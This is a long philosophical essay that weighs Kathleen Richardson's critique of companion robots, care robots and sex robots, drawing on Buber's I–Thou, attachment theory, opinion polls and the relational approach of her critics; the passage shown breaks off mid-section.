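# Kathleen Richardson's Dialogical Critique of Companion Robots and AI Partners

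## Richardson's work and Buber's two kinds of relation

Kathleen Richardson is an anthropologist and Professor of Ethics and Culture of Robots and AI at De Montfort University. She argues that a machine cannot be a partner in a relationship, because only the human takes part in it (the one-sidedness claim). She also argues that companion machines replace human relationships and deepen people's isolation (the substitution claim).

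The one-sidedness claim is conceptual. It depends on what a relationship is and what a machine is, so a survey in which people reported loving their robots would not affect it. The substitution claim is empirical, and it could be false even if the one-sidedness claim is true, because someone might chat with a program every evening and still see friends as often as before. Richardson tends to make the two claims together. In the introduction to her latest book, she writes that robots are not alive, conscious or sentient, and immediately adds that they are harmful to us.

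Richardson criticises companion AI, meaning chatbots or robots that people are offered, or use, as friends, carers or romantic partners. She takes her vocabulary from attachment theory, a branch of psychology, and from the philosophy of Martin Buber (1878–1965), a Vienna-born Jewish thinker who taught in Frankfurt and later in Jerusalem.

### From the MIT labs to *Sex Robots*

Richardson's interest in robots grew out of her politics. In *Sex Robots*, Richardson (2025) recalls that as a teenage left-wing activist she watched Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* several times and believed that robots would free people from menial work to become poets and scientists. In the early 2000s she went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study how robots were made, as fieldwork for a Cambridge doctorate in social anthropology. She knew that the labs were building robots in human form and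 assumed that these were meant to lighten work, but the researchers were building them to be "socially interactive" and "companions". One of the best known, Kismet, received funding from the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The discovery shocked her, and she has studied machines in relational roles ever since.

She finished her doctorate in 2008. She then held a British Academy fellowship at University College London, studying robots as therapy for autistic children, and later joined DREAM, a Europe-wide project on the same subject. De Montfort University's profile *Professor Kathleen Richardson* lists two books from these years, *An Anthropology of Robots and AI* (2015) and *Challenging Sociality*. In 2015 she and a colleague launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots. According to the profile, the campaign was concerned with how new technologies affect human relations and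 with the new inequalities they might create between men and women and between adults and children. In *The Politics of Love*, published on the website of a later project, Richardson describes the campaign mainly as a warning against pretending that such machines can replace human relationships.

Buber first appears in her published work at about the same time. In September 2015 she submitted an essay applying his philosophy to robots to the journal *AI & Society*. The journal put it online in February 2017 and printed it in 2019 in a special issue, *Ethics of AI and Robotics*, for which she wrote the editorial. Her answer remained open to debate in that issue, where one contributor, Stefan Trausan-Matu, asked in his title whether it is possible "to grow an I–Thou relation with an artificial agent".

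Polity published her book *Sex Robots: The End of Love*, under contract since 2018, in September 2025. The book makes the substitution claim in its strongest form, grouping companion robots and AI girlfriends with sex dolls and calling them all a Trojan horse, a gift that will do irrevocable harm.

### The two primary words

Buber begins *I and Thou* with the idea that people face the world with two different attitudes. He published the book in German in 1923, and it has two English translations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Buber* records. Ronald Gregor Smith's 1937 translation, which Richardson quotes in her essay, uses the term "primary words" for I–Thou and I–It. Walter Kaufmann's 1970 translation uses "basic words" instead, and replaces I–Thou with I–You, which means the same thing.

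Buber's primary words, I–Thou and I–It, are pairs, and each is an attitude more than a piece of speech. A man can say "you" to his wife and mean It. Buber remarks that even whispering an amorous You is hardly dangerous if one means only experiencing and using, the two verbs that define I–It. Perceiving, wanting and thinking about something all belong to I–It because each has an object. That object can be a person, and replacing "it" with "he" or "she" doesn't change the relation. An employee whom a manager sees only as a bundle of skills is therefore an It for that manager. In I–Thou, a person meets the other as a whole being, with no purpose or prior knowledge between them.

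Buber thinks the "I" is different in each pair. He writes that "There is no I as such", rejecting the idea of a single self that sometimes treats people well and sometimes uses them. The I of I–It stands apart, a subject surrounded by contents, while the I of I–Thou exists only in addressing someone and takes the whole person to say. He supports this with a story about childhood, in which "Man becomes an I through a You." An infant begins in relation, before it has any sense of itself. As other beings come and go, the child gradually notices the one partner who is always there, which is itself. Only then can it step back and examine things as objects.

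This is the core of dialogical philosophy, the view that a self exists only in relation to someone whom it addresses and who can answer. The view matters to Richardson because it implies that what people spend their time addressing shapes who they become. In *The human relationship in the ethics of robotics* (2017), the *AI & Society* essay, Richardson asks what kind of human would result from taking a machine as the direct object of an interaction.

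### Why relation is mutual

Richardson quotes Buber in the Gregor Smith translation: "Relation is mutual. My Thou affects me, as I affect it". Experience is not mutual for Buber, because it happens inside the person who has it, and the thing experienced contributes nothing and is unchanged. He applies this point to love, and that passage supports the one-sidedness claim more than anything else in the book. He says that feelings are something a person has, while love occurs between two people, so feelings accompany love but do not constitute it. On this account, an owner may feel real tenderness towards a robot, but that tenderness is a fact about the owner. Even sincere testimony about how strong the feeling is cannot show that there is a relationship.

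For Buber, a mutual relation need not be an equal one. In an afterword of 1957, he discusses relationships that can never become fully mutual without turning into something else. A teacher has to experience the lesson from the pupil's side as well as their own. If the pupil began doing the same for the teacher, the two might become friends, but the teaching would end. He says the same of a psychotherapist and a patient. In the first part of the book, he even allows that the relation can hold when the other person is unaware of it. The one-sidedness claim therefore cannot rest only on the inequality between a robot and its owner, since Buber's own examples include very unequal pairs. It needs the stronger premise that the machine takes no part at all. Richardson does assert this, saying that robots might at best mimic behaviours and relations but do not participate as living beings.

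### Why I–It is not a sin

Buber holds that human life needs both pairs, so they do not divide into good and bad. No I–Thou meeting lasts, which Buber calls the "sublime melancholy of our lot". When someone notices the colour of a friend's hair or the friend's manner of speech, the friend becomes for that moment a He or a She with qualities. Knowledge depends on this change, since people can compare, measure and order only what has become an It. Buber writes that "without It a human being cannot live", but adds that whoever lives only with It is not human. The I–It attitude does not come from evil, but it becomes harmful when people let it take over.

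For a Buberian, the fact that someone stands in an I–It relation to a robot is no more an objection to the robot than it would be to a kettle. Richardson concludes that robots have limited potential as "relational others" because they arise from an instrumental ground, but this conclusion is about what robots can be. To show that making or using them is wrong, she must also show either that their makers pass off an It as a Thou or that the It crowds out human beings. The crowding-out argument repeats the substitution claim, and Buber's philosophy contains no figures to support it. Buber did expect something similar, writing that as people's capacity to experience and use grows, their power to relate generally decreases, but he offered this as a diagnosis of history.

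An ordinary purchase shows how the two attitudes mix. In her editorial for the special issue, Richardson argues that dealings between a customer and a cashier may be formal, yet the cashier never becomes a tool. They may exchange a price and a receipt without looking up, but the cashier can still take offence or ask about the customer's bad knee. A real meeting remains possible throughout, even if neither of them pursues it. Buber makes a similar point about business. A businessman who tried to confront everyone he dealt with as a Thou would undo his own work, but a good one goes as far in that direction as he can and works out the limit again each day.

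Buber distinguishes two ways of relating to the world, while Richardson distinguishes two kinds of being. For Buber, a cashier can become an It to a customer who only uses her. Richardson, according to her De Montfort University profile, maintains "a profound ontological difference between persons and things", and on that view the cashier remains a person whatever the customer's attitude. The difference hardly matters with cashiers, because both thinkers would want the customer to acknowledge her, but it matters much more when someone is relating to something that is not human.

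### Three spheres and a tree

Buber says that relation arises in three spheres:

- Life with nature. Here relation stays below the level of language. Creatures stir across from us but cannot come to us, and the Thou we say to them sticks at the threshold of speech.
- Life with people. Here relation enters language, and each side can both give and receive the Thou.
- Life with spiritual beings. Here we hear no Thou and yet feel addressed, and we answer by creating, thinking and acting. The making of art belongs in this sphere.

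In all three, he adds, a person also addresses the "eternal You", his name for God.

Buber's example from nature is a tree, and it helps Richardson's critics. He lists ways of looking at a tree as an object. Someone can see it as a picture, all light and green, or as a movement of sap and breathing leaves. A botanist can assign it to a species, a physicist can see in it only the working of laws, and a mathematician can reduce it to numbers. All of this is I–It. But it can also happen, "if will and grace are joined", that the onlooker is drawn into a relation and the tree stops being an It. The onlooker need not forget the botany, which is now part of one whole. Buber insists that this is not a play of the imagination or a mood, and in the same passage he says that relation is reciprocity. When he raises the question of whether the tree has a consciousness like ours, he answers that he has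 no experience of that.

In the 1957 afterword, Buber tries to answer readers who kept asking what reciprocity with a tree could be. He places animals at the "threshold of mutuality" because they can respond to a human approach, often astonishingly well. A plant cannot reply, but Buber finds in it a "reciprocity of being itself", and he places everything from the stones to the stars a step before the threshold. He then describes a man-made object, a Doric column in a church wall in Syracuse, which confronted him in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy more bluntly calls the relation with nature "pre-dialogic", on the ground that for Buber it is not reciprocal. This reading makes the doctrine neater but contradicts Buber's own sentence about the tree.

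Buber allows that a tree or a column can be a Thou, which raises the question of why a robot could not be one. Richardson's 2017 essay quotes Buber on mutuality but omits the tree, so it does not answer this question directly. Buber never required the tree to have a mind, so a Buberian cannot reach Richardson's conclusion simply by saying that robots lack minds. The example gives much less help to anyone who wants a robot for a partner, because the tree does not answer its admirer and nobody supposes that it returns affection. Buber also says that every means is an obstacle to encounter, and people acquire companion robots as a means to comfort or company. At most, the example suggests that someone might occasionally stand before a robot as Buber stood before the column, but that person would still have nobody to talk to.

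Buber's passage on infancy is closer to the modern case. He describes a baby reaching out for contact before there is anything to reach for, and later settling on a shaggy toy bear or holding a conversation with a bubbling kettle. He calls this an innate drive to turn everything into a Thou. Where the child finds only an image of a living being, "it supplies the living activity from its own fullness". This also describes someone confiding in a machine very well, and it puts all the activity on the human side. Buber writes without scorn, since the teddy bear is part of how the child learns to relate at all.

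### Attachment theory

Attachment theory is the psychological theory that early bonds with caregivers shape how a person relates to others. John Bowlby of the Tavistock Clinic in London developed it with Mary Ainsworth, who spent four years on his research team there. According to the theory, children are born with a drive to form close bonds, which help them survive and serve as a foundation for later relationships. In *An Ethological Approach to Personality Development*, their history of the partnership, Ainsworth and Bowlby (1991) recall that Ainsworth's later research in Uganda and Baltimore gave his ideas empirical support.

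Richardson herself combined Buber's ideas with attachment theory. Bindel (2025), in *The disturbing allure of sex robots*, a review of Richardson's book, mistakenly credits Buber with "work on attachment theory", an understandable error because he wrote about infants. In the 2017 essay, Richardson takes from developmental psychology the finding that a caregiver has a dynamic effect on a child, and proposes extending it, as she says Buber did, to relationships throughout life. By the 2025 book, she calls the combination I-you attachment, meaning mutual human bonds free of ownership. Caon (2026), in *Property, Personhood, and the End of Love*, a review of the book, notes that Richardson refers to Buber and to attachment theory separately in building the idea.

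The two halves of Richardson's account, attachment theory and Buber's I–Thou, do not fit together perfectly. An attachment lasts for years, through absences and bad moods, while I–Thou comes by grace and soon lapses into I–It. Buber also thought a person could have an I–Thou relation with a tree, whereas Richardson reserves I-you attachment for human beings. Attachment theory gives her a body of observation, which Buber never claimed to offer; he said that he had no doctrine and only pointed at something. But the observations she draws on are mostly of small children and the people who look after them. They are good evidence that human care matters enormously at the start of life, but finding out whether adults with chatbots end up with fewer or poorer human bonds would require studies of those adults.

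## Care robots and the argument in AI & Society

The case for care robots is more sympathetic than the case for most of the machines Richardson criticises, and she reports it near the start of her *AI & Society* essay. She quotes an EU estimate that Europe would be short of 20.8 million people of working age by 2030. Roboticists proposed replacing companions, therapists and paid carers with machines, partly to save money in health budgets.

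She adds that women have always done most of this work unpaid, so its cost only became obvious when someone had to pay the market price. The people now redefining care as a job for machines are mostly men. Richardson knows many roboticists who shared childcare, but only one who took leave to look after his child. This raises a fair question about who gets to define care, but it doesn't settle whether a robot can be a companion, which Richardson addresses in a separate argument.

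The argument concerns only the robot as a "direct object" of a relationship. It doesn't cover machines that just lift a patient or fetch a glass of water, because nobody offers them as friends.

### From "I" and "you" to Pepper

The essay takes in feral children, monkeys and the MIT labs on the way to its conclusion, but its reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. "I" and "you" are forms of address. They need a speaker and a listener, and in a relationship each affects the other.
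2. People develop the capacity for such relationships, along with speech and thought, because other humans care for them in infancy. Richardson calls this "species-specific sociality".
3. Roboticists start instead from Descartes' solitary thinking "I", for whom other people are separate objects. What they model as relation is therefore really use.
4. Robots are commodities, down to their parts, and can never exist outside property relations. (Here this mostly means that someone makes, owns and sells them; her later work widens the term.)
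5. So robots can at best mimic relationships and cannot be "relational others".

Her example is Pepper, a humanoid robot that SoftBank and Aldebaran Robotics promoted in 2015 as the "World's first personal robot". According to their press release, Pepper has an "emotion function" that responds to people's faces and words and to the surroundings, so that it is at ease around people it knows, happy when praised and scared when the lights go down. *Are friends electric?*, a paper on the benefits and risks of human–robot relationships, gives customer assistance and education as typical commercial uses for robots like Pepper, so they may not usually be used in care homes. But suppose a care home buys one and a resident tells it that it has done well.

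When Pepper acts happy and the resident smiles, each has affected the other in a thin sense, as Buber's mutuality seems to require, but a thermostat and a room affect each other too. If the step about speakers and listeners is to exclude Pepper, a listener has to be someone to whom the praise matters, and the essay never quite explains what that takes. In *Emotions in Relation*, Damiano and Dumouchel (2020) ask whether robots can "affectively coordinate" with humans, instead of whether robots can have emotions. By that standard, the exchange might count for something even if Pepper feels nothing, but it would not give the resident a listener in Richardson's sense.

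The step about upbringing shows another difference between a small child and Pepper. The child is at ease around familiar people because they have fed and comforted it, often for years, whereas Pepper seems at ease around people it recognizes because its makers designed it that way.

The press release also illustrates what Richardson means by the solitary "I". It describes emotion as a state inside one unit. Faces and words trigger this state, which then changes the unit's output. Richardson calls this "mechanical sociality" and connects it with some roboticists' belief that humans are themselves machines. To show how odd that belief can look from outside, she retells a story from the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who had just arrived at MIT when it happened. One morning, Turkle saw a therapy patient who had for months used the image of "being a machine" to express emptiness and despair. At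 a party that evening, a computer-science student grew impatient with a debate about whether machines could think and said "I'm a machine and I think". Someone who shares the student's view may well find nothing missing in Pepper. But this is a point about designers, who can build things that work even if their theory of human beings is mistaken.

As for property, SoftBank sells Pepper, and the fear of the dark comes with the purchase.

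### Evidence from children, monkeys and opinion polls

Most of the essay's evidence concerns upbringing, and the oddest of it is stories of children supposedly raised by animals. Richardson herself says such stories are notoriously hard to verify. She draws on a 1940 survey by Robert Zingg, who collected thirty-one cases but gave ages for only four of the children. The youngest was two when abandoned, so even that child had probably had two years of human care. She also notes a report that a missionary made up the story of Kamala and Amala, the "wolf children" of Midnapore in India, to raise money.

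Even the true stories would be hard to interpret, because a child found in the woods without speech has gone without human company but may also have been starving, and perhaps had difficulties before anyone abandoned it. Zingg saw the same effects in children whom cruel or insane parents had shut away from human company. That comparison is more useful because it doesn't depend on stories about wolves, and it does support the claim that infants need more than food.

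Harry Harlow's experiments with infant macaques support it better. Harlow separated the monkeys from their mothers and gave them two artificial ones, a wire figure with a feeding bottle and a figure covered in soft cloth. The infants went to the wire figure to eat and spent the rest of their time on the cloth one. When he later put them with other monkeys, they could not mate and were distressed and aggressive. Richardson uses the result to show that depriving an animal of its own species harms it. The result also shows that an infant can form what looks like a strong attachment to an object that does nothing in return. This casts doubt on the view that people will feel nothing for robots, and also on the view that a strong feeling proves the object is good enough.

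But Harlow's monkeys were infants without mothers, while the typical user of a care robot is an adult who has had decades of human company. Richardson criticizes roboticists for testing their machines on people who have already received human care. The criticism is reasonable, since those people bring to the robot abilities they gained from other humans. But their earlier care also makes the deprivation studies a poor guide to how a robot would affect an eighty-year-old. Her proposal that partners continue to shape a person throughout life may be right, but it needs other evidence.

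Research with actual robots provides more direct evidence. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI*, an essay on robots as partners, discusses work by Okumura and colleagues, who showed that children can share attention with a robot by looking where it looks, but do not learn from this as they do with a human. This finding fits species-specific sociality quite well without relying on examples of wolves or wire mothers, but it only concerns children.

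Richardson's other evidence is a 2012 Eurobarometer, one of the EU's regular opinion polls, in which 60% of citizens wanted to ban robots from the care of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. General hostility to robots doesn't explain the figure, because 70% of respondents in the same survey had a positive view of them, as European Sources Online reports. But the 60% may not have been objecting to artificial companions. *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel's analysis of the 2012, 2014 and 2017 waves, with about 80,000 respondents in 27 countries, gives the definition of a robot that interviewers read out at the start. It mentions a co-worker on the factory floor, a robot cleaner and search and rescue. Respondents who were picturing a factory robot might have wanted it kept out of care for reasons that have little to do with Buber.

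The later waves asked people how comfortable they would be, on a scale from 0 to 9, with robots providing "services and companionship" to elderly and infirm people. The average was 3.44 in 2014 and 3.34 in 2017, so most of the discomfort seems to have lasted. Yet in 2017 people were slightly less comfortable with a robot operating on them (3.19) and with riding in a driverless car (2.87), neither of which is a relationship. The question also combined services with companionship, so it is unclear which one made people uncomfortable.

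A more recent survey of 1,092 Europeans, *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU* (2024), found that respondents were less accepting of robots for patients they considered more vulnerable. Those who had already used such robots had more positive attitudes. The link with vulnerability is consistent with Richardson's view that robots should be kept away from infants especially. None of these polls tested the substitution claim that care robots reduce human contact. Testing it would require counting visits and conversations in care homes before and after the robots arrived. A robot that takes over the lifting could leave nurses more time to talk, or it could give managers a reason to employ fewer nurses.

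### Does an instrumental origin settle it?

Richardson's conclusion depends heavily on her inference that robots are limited as relational others because they were created as instruments. But the purpose for which something is created doesn't generally determine what it can become. A couple may have a child because they want someone to inherit the farm, but the child is still just as much a person. Breeders produce guide dogs for a job, but the dogs can still respond to their owners.

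Her own fieldwork also makes the origin of robots look less purely instrumental than this. At MIT she met a researcher with post-traumatic stress disorder who used theories of the condition to design a memory system for her robot, and another with repetitive strain injury in his hands who built a robot hand. Richardson says the researchers treated the machines as extensions of themselves. I–It seems a crude label for that relationship, though it doesn't make the robot a Thou.

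Being owned does not seem to be what rules robots out as partners, given what Richardson says about animals. She grants that people buy and sell them, but says that animals' bodies and "lived experiences" exist outside human-made artefacts, so they are pulled into property relations without being property by nature. A cow that a farmer owns is therefore still a sentient other. If being owned were enough to exclude a partner, it would exclude the cow, and it would once have excluded enslaved people, a result that Richardson would plainly reject. Ending ownership would not make robots partners either, since a Pepper robot that no one could legally own would be no better at listening.

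She might answer that she also means what robots are made of, since a company manufactured every part of Pepper for sale. But an artificial hip doesn't make anyone less of a husband. A body made entirely of such parts does seem different, and an I–Thou relation with it seems harder to imagine. That is presumably because we doubt that it has lived experience, which is what distinguished the cow.

Now suppose that a machine did have experiences. Richardson appears to rule out a relationship in advance, because she says that robots may develop "in extraordinary ways" and still have only limited potential as relational others. Her reasons don't support a conclusion that strong:

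- Ownership would remain, at least at first. But it would now be a wrong done to the machine, and a reason to change the law, much more than proof that the machine could not answer.
- The lack of experience would be gone by hypothesis, and with it the best reason for calling the relation one-sided.
- The lack of a human upbringing would probably remain, and it might matter a good deal. Humans could no more meet the needs of penguins or bees, Richardson writes, than those animals could meet ours. A conscious machine might be as foreign to us as a penguin, which would make friendship difficult. But difficulty isn't one-sidedness, and Buber placed animals at the threshold of mutuality without asking who had raised them.

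The verb "grow" in Trausan-Matu's title suggests another possibility, that people might raise a conscious machine and so supply some of what it lacked. Richardson's account of childhood describes what an infant needs from those who raise it. It doesn't obviously rule out an adult addressing a being who grew up differently.

None of this helps the case for Pepper, because the 2015 press release describes inputs and responses and gives no reason to think Pepper feels fear when the lights go down. I think the claim that a relationship with Pepper is one-sided is sound, and that Pepper's lack of experience is enough to support it. The premises about Descartes and ownership add little. But if the claim rests on a lack of experience, it holds for a given machine only as long as that machine has no experiences, so Richardson cannot treat it as a permanent truth about anything people manufacture.

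### Critics who start from the relation

Some philosophers think it is wrong to begin with properties that Pepper lacks, such as the capacity to have experiences. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, describes the "standard" approach as first finding out what properties a thing has and then deciding what we owe it. He looks instead at moral relations and at what makes it possible for people to ascribe moral status to anything. David Gunkel, who published *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines* in 2014, also argues that moral standing arises from how we relate to a thing. If a resident thanks Pepper every evening and protests when a porter kicks it, an ethicist who takes this view will want to examine that behavior before asking whether the robot has a mind.

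In her essay, Richardson responds to Gunkel and to Kate Darling, who wrote in 2012 about extending legal rights to social robots. She says that arguments for robot rights map human relations with animals onto machines, which she calls "wholly incoherent". She again blames Descartes, who grouped bodies, animals and machines together, separate from the mind. Only someone who already thinks of a dog as a sort of mechanism will find it natural to compare the dog with a robot. She adds that people can bond with a dog because humans cared for them first, so the bond with an animal is not the core human relationship and is a poor model for a new one.

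This is a good reply to anyone who argues that because we protect dogs, we should protect robots. It has much less force against Coeckelbergh, whose approach doesn't need the comparison. Against him, Richardson can only point to differences between robots and living things, such as that robots do not participate as "living and sexed relational beings" (she never explains why a partner has to be sexed). Those are properties, and he disputes that properties should come first. It is slightly strange for a philosopher of relation to have to rely on them. The two mean different things by "relation". For Richardson it takes two participants, while for Coeckelbergh the way people treat and talk about a thing may be enough to raise a moral question.

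But I don't think they have to disagree about partners. A newborn baby has moral standing long before it can return a friendship, so something can have standing without being able to be a partner. Coeckelbergh could be right that our habits give a robot some standing, even if the resident's evenings with Pepper are one-sided. Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Response*, replies to six commentaries on his paper "You, Robot" and reconsiders whether to keep the word "quasi-other", a notion the abstract describes as "dangerously indeterminate". Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, would take the relational approach further and asks whether robot ethics has explored relationships with non-human entities deeply enough.

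Beata Stawarska is closer to Richardson, who quotes her earlier book against philosophies that put the first person before the relation. In her paper for the special issue, *Primacy of I–you connectedness revisited* (2019), Stawarska argues from the ordinary use of pronouns that "I" and "you" are inseparable and that speakers alternate between them. This supports Richardson's attack on the solitary "I", but it gives less support for excluding machines, because Stawarska extends I–you connectedness beyond live speech to thinking and writing, where the addressee may be "living, imagined, or virtual". On this view, a widow who writes to her dead husband is addressing someone, even though he will never reply. The resident who talks to Pepper might be doing the same sort of thing. But addressing an imagined "you" does not make it a participant, and Stawarska still finds the clearest case in living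 speech, with its "mutual address".

### Useful because nobody is there

Two education researchers, Wegerif and Major (2018), make the boldest use of Buber against the intersubjective view in the same volume. In *Buber, educational technology, and the expansion of dialogic space*, they use his examples of the tree and the cat to argue that dialogue depends on a person's orientation and doesn't need a second consciousness. Their evidence is ELIZA, a 1966 program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns and reflecting people's words back to them. Weizenbaum wanted to show how stupid such software was. To his surprise, intelligent people who knew how it worked spent hours talking to it. According to Wegerif and Major, it helped these people with their problems, and they conclude that "ELIZA proves Buber right".

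Wegerif and Major also mention AVATAR therapy, in which patients with distressing voices talk to a digital representation of what they hear. A trial by Craig and colleagues (2018) found large benefits. But the dialogue here is with the patient's own voices, and Wegerif and Major acknowledge that the computer extends a person's reflection and isn't an alternative consciousness. Elsewhere they call computers "an obvious 'It'" that can only simulate a Thou. They are therefore much closer to Richardson on the one-sidedness claim than their slogan suggests. They disagree with her about whether a one-sided exchange can do a person good, and ELIZA's users are some reason to think that it can. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It calls social robots partners already, "in a sense", because people, unlike the robots, are so eager for social relationships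 that it takes very little for them to see something as a partner.

Wegerif and Major think a machine's lack of feelings can be an advantage. Pupils who might feel rude keeping a teacher waiting can take their time with a computer and discuss its question among themselves before typing an answer, so even a dull quiz gets them talking to each other. Wegerif and Major also suggest that autistic children might benefit from a partner that asks questions patiently and has no feelings for them to worry about.

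In these cases the machine stands between people. Richardson acknowledges that machines sometimes mediate relations between people, but she sets the matter aside, though she had reason to know it well from her work on the DREAM autism project. She is nevertheless suspicious of "robots for autism", which she lists with sex robots and robots for lonely old people as machines that are supposed to rescue humans from their social difficulties. A therapy robot belongs on that list if the child only gets better at being with the robot, because it has then become the direct object that Richardson criticises. It is an intermediary if the child practises with it and then turns more readily to a parent or a classmate.

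Okumura's finding is a reason for caution, since a child might happily follow a robot's gaze but learn little from it. A trial could settle the question for a particular therapy. It would compare children who work with a robot and a therapist with children who work with a therapist alone, by observing both groups with other people when no robot is present.

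## Sex robots and the 2025 book

In September 2015, the month she submitted her Buber essay, Richardson published *The Asymmetrical ‘Relationship’*, a four-page paper answering David Levy, a leading advocate of sex robots. In *Love and Sex with Robots*, Levy compared buying a sex robot to paying a prostitute, and used research on why people pay for sex to work out why they might want a sex robot. Richardson accepted the comparison but used it to argue against sex robots.

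A buyer and a seller of sex have equal rights in law, but Richardson argues that only the buyer's feelings count during the exchange. She quotes men who buy sex from a 2009 study by Farley, Bindel and Golding. One compared buying sex to "renting a girlfriend or wife", and another felt sorry for the women but wanted it anyway. According to the study, the men often understood a woman's situation but then imagined that she felt whatever they wanted her to feel. An owner can do this effortlessly with a robot, because it has no feelings to contradict what the owner imagines.

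This is also where the comparison is weakest, because a buyer who ignores a woman's distress wrongs her, but a robot's owner doesn't wrong the robot. Richardson agrees that a machine can't be harmed, as she told Murphy (2017) in *Kathleen Richardson makes the case against sex robots*. Any harm must therefore fall on other people, through what owners come to expect of them, and whether this happens is an empirical question. Hancock (2020), in *Should society accept sex robots?*, objects to the campaign's talk of "similarities" between sex workers and sex robots. Richardson had already replied in 2015 that Levy, not she, drew the parallels.

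Levy also suggested that robots could reduce prostitution. Richardson answered that dolls and vibrators were already on sale, yet the share of men who reported ever having paid for sex rose from 5.6% in 1990 to 8.8% in 2000. These figures don't prove much, because RealDoll, the American company that pioneered lifelike dolls, only started selling them in the mid-1990s, and it would take a great many dolls to change the survey's result. It is also unknown what the share would have been without the dolls.

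Her answer is also in some tension with the substitution claim, since it is unclear why a doll would replace a girlfriend if it doesn't replace a prostitute. Richardson seems to think that a doll strengthens the habits it most resembles. She told Murphy that robots would become a new niche within pornography and prostitution, and that she had heard of a woman whom clients now paid to perform with dolls. Her view is consistent, but while the anecdote supports its prediction that using things goes along with using people, it doesn't support the prediction that only mutual relationships suffer.

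### Three pronouns

In *Sex Robots: The End of Love*, Richardson makes this argument part of a wider theory, which she organizes by pronoun. Caon describes the theory's three parts in detail.

The "egocentric I" treats persons as property. Someone who thinks this way sees other people as existing for a master's use, and Richardson finds the attitude in pornography, prostitution and child sexual abuse. She traces pornography back to the Greek *pórnē*, which she takes to mean a sex slave, and calls sex robots "3D porn". As Bindel summarises the argument, nobody can extract sex from a person and sell it, because a body is always part of someone. A buyer can only get round this by treating the body as an object. (Bindel praises the book, but she also co-wrote the 2009 study of buyers, so she is hardly a neutral reviewer.)

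Richardson also applies her claim about one-sidedness to sex, which is why she puts the "sex" in "sex robots" in quotation marks. She told Murphy that sex is a "co-experience" with another human being, so by her definition nothing a man does with a doll counts as sex. Someone who uses the word more broadly could reject this definition without disagreeing with her about any fact.

The "undifferentiated we" is a way of thinking that erases the distinction between people and machines. It began as a progressive criticism of hierarchy and patriarchy, and its proponents stress how connected everything is and distrust fixed categories. Richardson objects that some of those categories protected people. In her view, the phrase "sex work" equates paid sex with other jobs and hides the coercion and poverty behind it. The same thinking leads people to accept a machine as a companion, because if they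 distrust the boundary between humans and machines, they have no basis for saying that a doll is the wrong kind of thing to be one.

Both the egocentric I, which reduces people to things, and the undifferentiated we, which raises things to the level of people, make a woman and a doll interchangeable. Richardson calls any system with that result "property relations". Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, who would start robot ethics from how people treat a robot, presumably belong with the undifferentiated we. The label doesn't fit Coeckelbergh very well, since he can think a robot deserves some consideration and still think it very different from a person.

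Her alternative is I-you attachment, which requires vulnerability and give and take. Neither person may turn the other into an it.

The book goes well beyond the *AI & Society* essay, which mostly blamed Descartes and the roboticists who followed him. Richardson now traces the machines to a social cause, arguing that industries that sell access to women teach men to see women as property, so a doll as a girlfriend already seems natural when it goes on sale. She criticises progressive thinkers as well as patriarchal ones, and ends with a political programme. In the chapter on child abuse, she rejects the claim that childlike dolls could serve as therapy for offenders, for which Caon also finds little evidence.

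If damaged relationships create the demand for robots, many owners will have been isolated before they bought one, which makes the substitution claim harder to test. A survey that found owners lonely would not show that the robot caused their loneliness.

### A doll with a memory

RealDoll's next product is a good test of the framework. Fullerton (2026) reports in *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* that the company expects to charge $21,000 to $24,000 for a sex doll with a robotic head that talks, blinks and turns. Owners will also be able to talk to an avatar of the same character in an app. RealDoll's president, Sue Ennis, says that people who already have a relationship with a chatbot will be able to upload its personality to the doll. "You can actually build a relationship," she says, "and she will have memory".

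Suppose a man moves the personality of a chatbot he has talked to for a year into a doll. He has chosen the body, paid for the customisations and now owns the result, which illustrates the egocentric I. The undifferentiated we appears in the sales talk's use of "relationship" and "she". Even the memory is in a sense his property, because Ennis says everything stays on the user's device. The doll may bring up something he told the chatbot last spring, but there is still nobody there to whom it mattered. The personality's move from an app into a doll is also a very literal case of what Richardson means by interchangeability.

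Some of the robots will also give lessons in consent and, according to the article's summary, won't have sex until the owner has learned about it. He might learn something useful, but this is an odd way to teach him that another person may simply say no, because the robot's refusal is a feature he has bought and it ends when he finishes the lesson.

So far, only twelve owners are testing the new robots. Richardson admits in the book that "hardly any" sex robots were on sale when she wrote it, and in 2017 she expected them to end up as museum pieces. She wrote the book anyway because she thinks it would be too late to plan a response once the harm was done, and in the meantime she uses men's behaviour with dolls as a guide. That seems sensible, but her prediction of irrevocable harm is untested, since there have been too few owners for anyone to measure what sex robots do to human relationships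 on a large scale.

### From a ban to abolition

Richardson's demands have grown over the years, though not in a straight line:

- In 2015, ITPro's *Campaign calls for ban of AI sex robots* reported the launch as an attempt to stop people making the machines. The campaign's own website was vaguer. As the philosopher John Danaher noted on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), it opposed the development of sex robots but also spoke of encouraging roboticists to "examine their own conscience".
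- In 2017, Richardson told Murphy that a ban would make no difference to the objectification of women. She wanted to abolish the commercial sex trade.
- She also gave written evidence for the CREEPER Act, a US bill of 2017 against childlike sex dolls. De Montfort University's *The Ethics of Sex Robots and Harms to Women and Girls* records that the House of Representatives passed it but the Senate did not.
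- Later, in Feminist Current's *An open letter on the dangers of normalizing sex dolls*, the campaign asked the EU and the UK to hold public consultations before legislating. It objected to companies marketing dolls as "girlfriends" or "wives".
- In 2020, as Yalcinkaya (2020), in *Shock horror*, reported, Richardson wanted to ban companies from marketing sex robots as replacements for human relationships.
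- The 2025 manifesto, which also appears on the website of The Politics of Love, calls for the abolition of every industry rooted in property relations. Its list includes pornography, prostitution, militarism and animal abuse, and it tells readers to go vegan.

The demand about marketing follows most directly from the claim that relationships with robots are one-sided. If a robot cannot be a girlfriend, a company that sells it as one is misleading its customers, and a regulator could act on that without evidence about whether robots isolate people. A ban on the machines, or on whole industries, needs evidence of harm.

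### Are the harms shown?

Danaher, Earp and Sandberg, in *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, doubt that Richardson has such evidence. They reconstruct her 2015 paper as an argument from analogy:

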